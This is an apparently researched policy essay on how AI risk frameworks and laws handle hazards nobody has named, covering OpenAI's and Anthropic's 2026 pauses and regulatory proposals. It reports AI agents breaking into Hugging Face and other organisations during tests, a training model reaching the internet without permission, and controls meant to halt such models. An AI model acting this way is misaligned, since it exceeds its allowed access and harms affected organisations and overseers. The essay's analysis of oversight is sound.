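Under its current risk framework, OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An unidentified hazard fails the measurability criterion, because nobody can measure a capability without knowing what it is.

OpenAI keeps a separate list, the Research Categories, for threats it understands less well. It develops descriptions and tests for these threats, which could eventually turn them into tracked hazards. This work is useful, but a hazard on the list has no rating that would trigger safeguards. Someone at OpenAI also has to think of a hazard before it can be listed.

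For tracked hazards, the framework is fairly demanding as written. A model with High capability must have safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards that level requires. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and argues that without this the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. As with Anthropic, a competitor's behavior can therefore change what the trigger requires.

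### Laws that look for hazards nobody has listed

The EU code requires developers to always assess four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and to search for others. The search starts from broad kinds of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and past incidents and near misses count as evidence. Developers' testing must include open-ended work that could reveal unexpected behavior.

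This is the closest of the four rules to Grant and Quiggin's advice, because it makes a company investigate without first describing the hazard. But the code has no measure of whether a search keeps finding new problems. If testers found six new kinds of failure in their last 100 hours, the developer would have to assess those six. The code would not automatically stop the release, even if a seventh was likely. A developer could also satisfy the duty with a poor search, unless the AI Office examined how well the search worked.

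The AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission about a model. One ground for an alert is a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". To use this ground, the panel would need to describe the danger, even if it had good evidence that the developer's list of risks was incomplete.

Incident reporting can reveal a hazard that nobody foresaw, but usually only after it has done damage. The EU defines a serious incident mainly by its effects, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident can therefore qualify even if nobody had identified its cause as a hazard. Developers that follow the code must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

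California's law relies more on foresight. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI uses a similar definition in its document for complying with the Californian and European rules. A developer could apply such a definition carefully without ever considering dangers that nobody had foreseen.

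California's list of reportable incidents is also narrow. Most of its categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers during a test, the incident might not clearly fit any category. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in immediate danger.

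Reports of near misses would be more useful to a regulator that wants to estimate the chance of new types of incident. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they would provide more data, and they can show that a safeguard has failed before anyone gets hurt.

### Whether a written rule required the 2026 pauses

In 2026, AI models acted outside their developers' limits several times. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.

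| Pause | What preceded it | Did a written trigger require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks without some reinforcement learning, and a longer hold on its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and the possible Critical rating | Perhaps in part |
| Anthropic, August: no outside cyber tests or higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests | No |
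| OpenAI, September: 11 days without training or evaluating its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | No |
| Anthropic, November: at least six weeks' delay to training its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | No |

OpenAI's August pause is the hardest to classify. The company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for models it planned to release. Its Preparedness Framework required a halt for a model at the Critical level without specified safeguards, but when the pause began, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the pause as taking the time the company needed to meet its standards, and concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

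IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September. OpenAI's framework didn't require this pause, because none of its tracked categories covers a model that leaves its test environment. Anthropic's policy likewise didn't require a pause if a model broke into another organisation during a test. Both companies decided what to do after learning what had happened.

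Their decisions are close to Grant and Quiggin's principle that bad surprises in similar work are a reason for caution. A flexible company can respond to an event its rules don't cover, while one that only follows its list of triggers might continue. But no outsider could have predicted whether these incidents would lead to a pause, how long it would last or what would end it. A company under more commercial pressure could have treated the same event as a minor fault.

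*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, complains that no outsider saw the original schedule behind the delay Anthropic announced in November, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. It also notes that the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors. Its author believes the delay is real, since false statements in such a filing carry legal risks, but doubts it cost much, because Anthropic kept releasing other products.

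OpenAI has since written rules for some of these situations. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on the developer during training instead of at release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before each stage of a model's development. OpenAI had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, by then.

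OpenAI has also improved its fallback option. According to IT之家, a new control system can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. But somebody has to notice the problem before giving that order. In July, OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and the new system would have made little difference during that week.

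*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. Critics who see every pause as publicity should consider that overhead, although a company's willingness to accept it doesn't show that the monitoring works.

### Two proposals that don't depend on a named hazard

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News summarises them in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments when a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and before release. Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models, and the authorities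 could block training or use.

One of the principles comes close to a trigger for unidentified hazards. After a large increase in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, even if nobody had identified a danger. The measure is narrow and temporary, and it gives people time to study the model. A regulator could extend it.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Fourteen days is about an eighth of that time, while 60 to 90 days is between half and four fifths of it. The longer wait would give researchers a better chance of finding something new before the next model arrives.

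The proposal depends on someone defining a large increase in capability, and a developer could try to stay just below that threshold. During the wait, the company can still use the model for safety and security research, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts. The model could still cause harm during that research.

OpenAI's leaders published a different proposal within hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before its models passed each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

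They suggest setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln P(each token, given the tokens before it))

Lower perplexity is better because it means the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. A model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one in four.

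Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would respond to better training methods as well as to larger training runs. It also wouldn't require a list of hazards. But InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, because those values come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

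Some people who favor more caution think such proposals are far too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi rejects the assumption that careful engineering and moderate restraint can make the risks of superintelligence acceptable. If thezvi is right, a 90-day wait is a good way to find ordinary faults but does not address the largest danger.

### A duty of precaution under international law

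*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI. Scientists disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but according to the paper, most accept that it is above zero. The paper treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that now applies to existential threats as well as environmental ones.

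Druzin and colleagues then connect the principle to the human right to life, which requires governments to protect people from some threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that if AI might kill everyone, governments must act to reduce that risk. They find that existing laws mostly deal with separate problems such as privacy, consumer safety and cybersecurity.

The legal status of the precautionary principle is not settled enough to support this argument. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content.

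The right to life also covers identified hazards more clearly than unidentified ones. The United Nations Human Rights Committee describes the duty to protect life as covering "reasonably foreseeable" threats. AI help with a biological attack meets that standard, and extinction through loss of control may too, since many researchers have described how it could happen. A danger that nobody has described probably doesn't meet it. A government could still have to require searches for hazards because it can foresee surprises of some kind, but this would extend the duty considerably.

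Even a clear duty to act wouldn't determine when a government should stop a particular model, because rules as different as a reporting law and a worldwide pause might satisfy that duty. Patients who would die waiting for a treatment also have a right to life, so a court would have to weigh a restriction's effect on them.

### The case for letting innovation continue

In 2013, the heads of twelve large companies asked the EU to adopt the innovation principle. Kaivanto's formula already meets this modest demand.

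In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer takes the stronger position that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes will never happen. People also learn to manage a technology by using it, and those who would have benefited from a delayed product rarely know what they have lost.

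California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related concern in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. He objected that its focus on the largest models could hold back useful innovation while missing smaller models that were just as dangerous. Druzin and colleagues quote a passage describing the bill as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Supporters thought this made it the right time to regulate, while opponents thought it was a reason to wait for evidence.

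Thierer's default does not account for hazards that nobody has described, because nobody can make a compelling case about them in advance. It is also less persuasive for cyberattacks by AI agents, which have now happened, than for a story about a machine ending civilisation. But his argument gives people who want a delay good reason to explain what it will achieve.

The values in the release decision can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay must lower the probability of harm. A harmless model was worth 10 and a harmful one −1,000. Suppose the benefits arrive evenly over two years and a delay permanently loses those that would have arrived during it. A six-week delay would lose about 0.6, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of harm by at least about 0.06 percentage points. A one-year delay would have to lower it by about 0.5 points.

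These reductions are small, which favors short delays even if people dispute the probability of harm. But the company has to use the six weeks to strengthen its security or learn more about the model, and outsiders have little reason to believe it has achieved any reduction until it shows them what changed.
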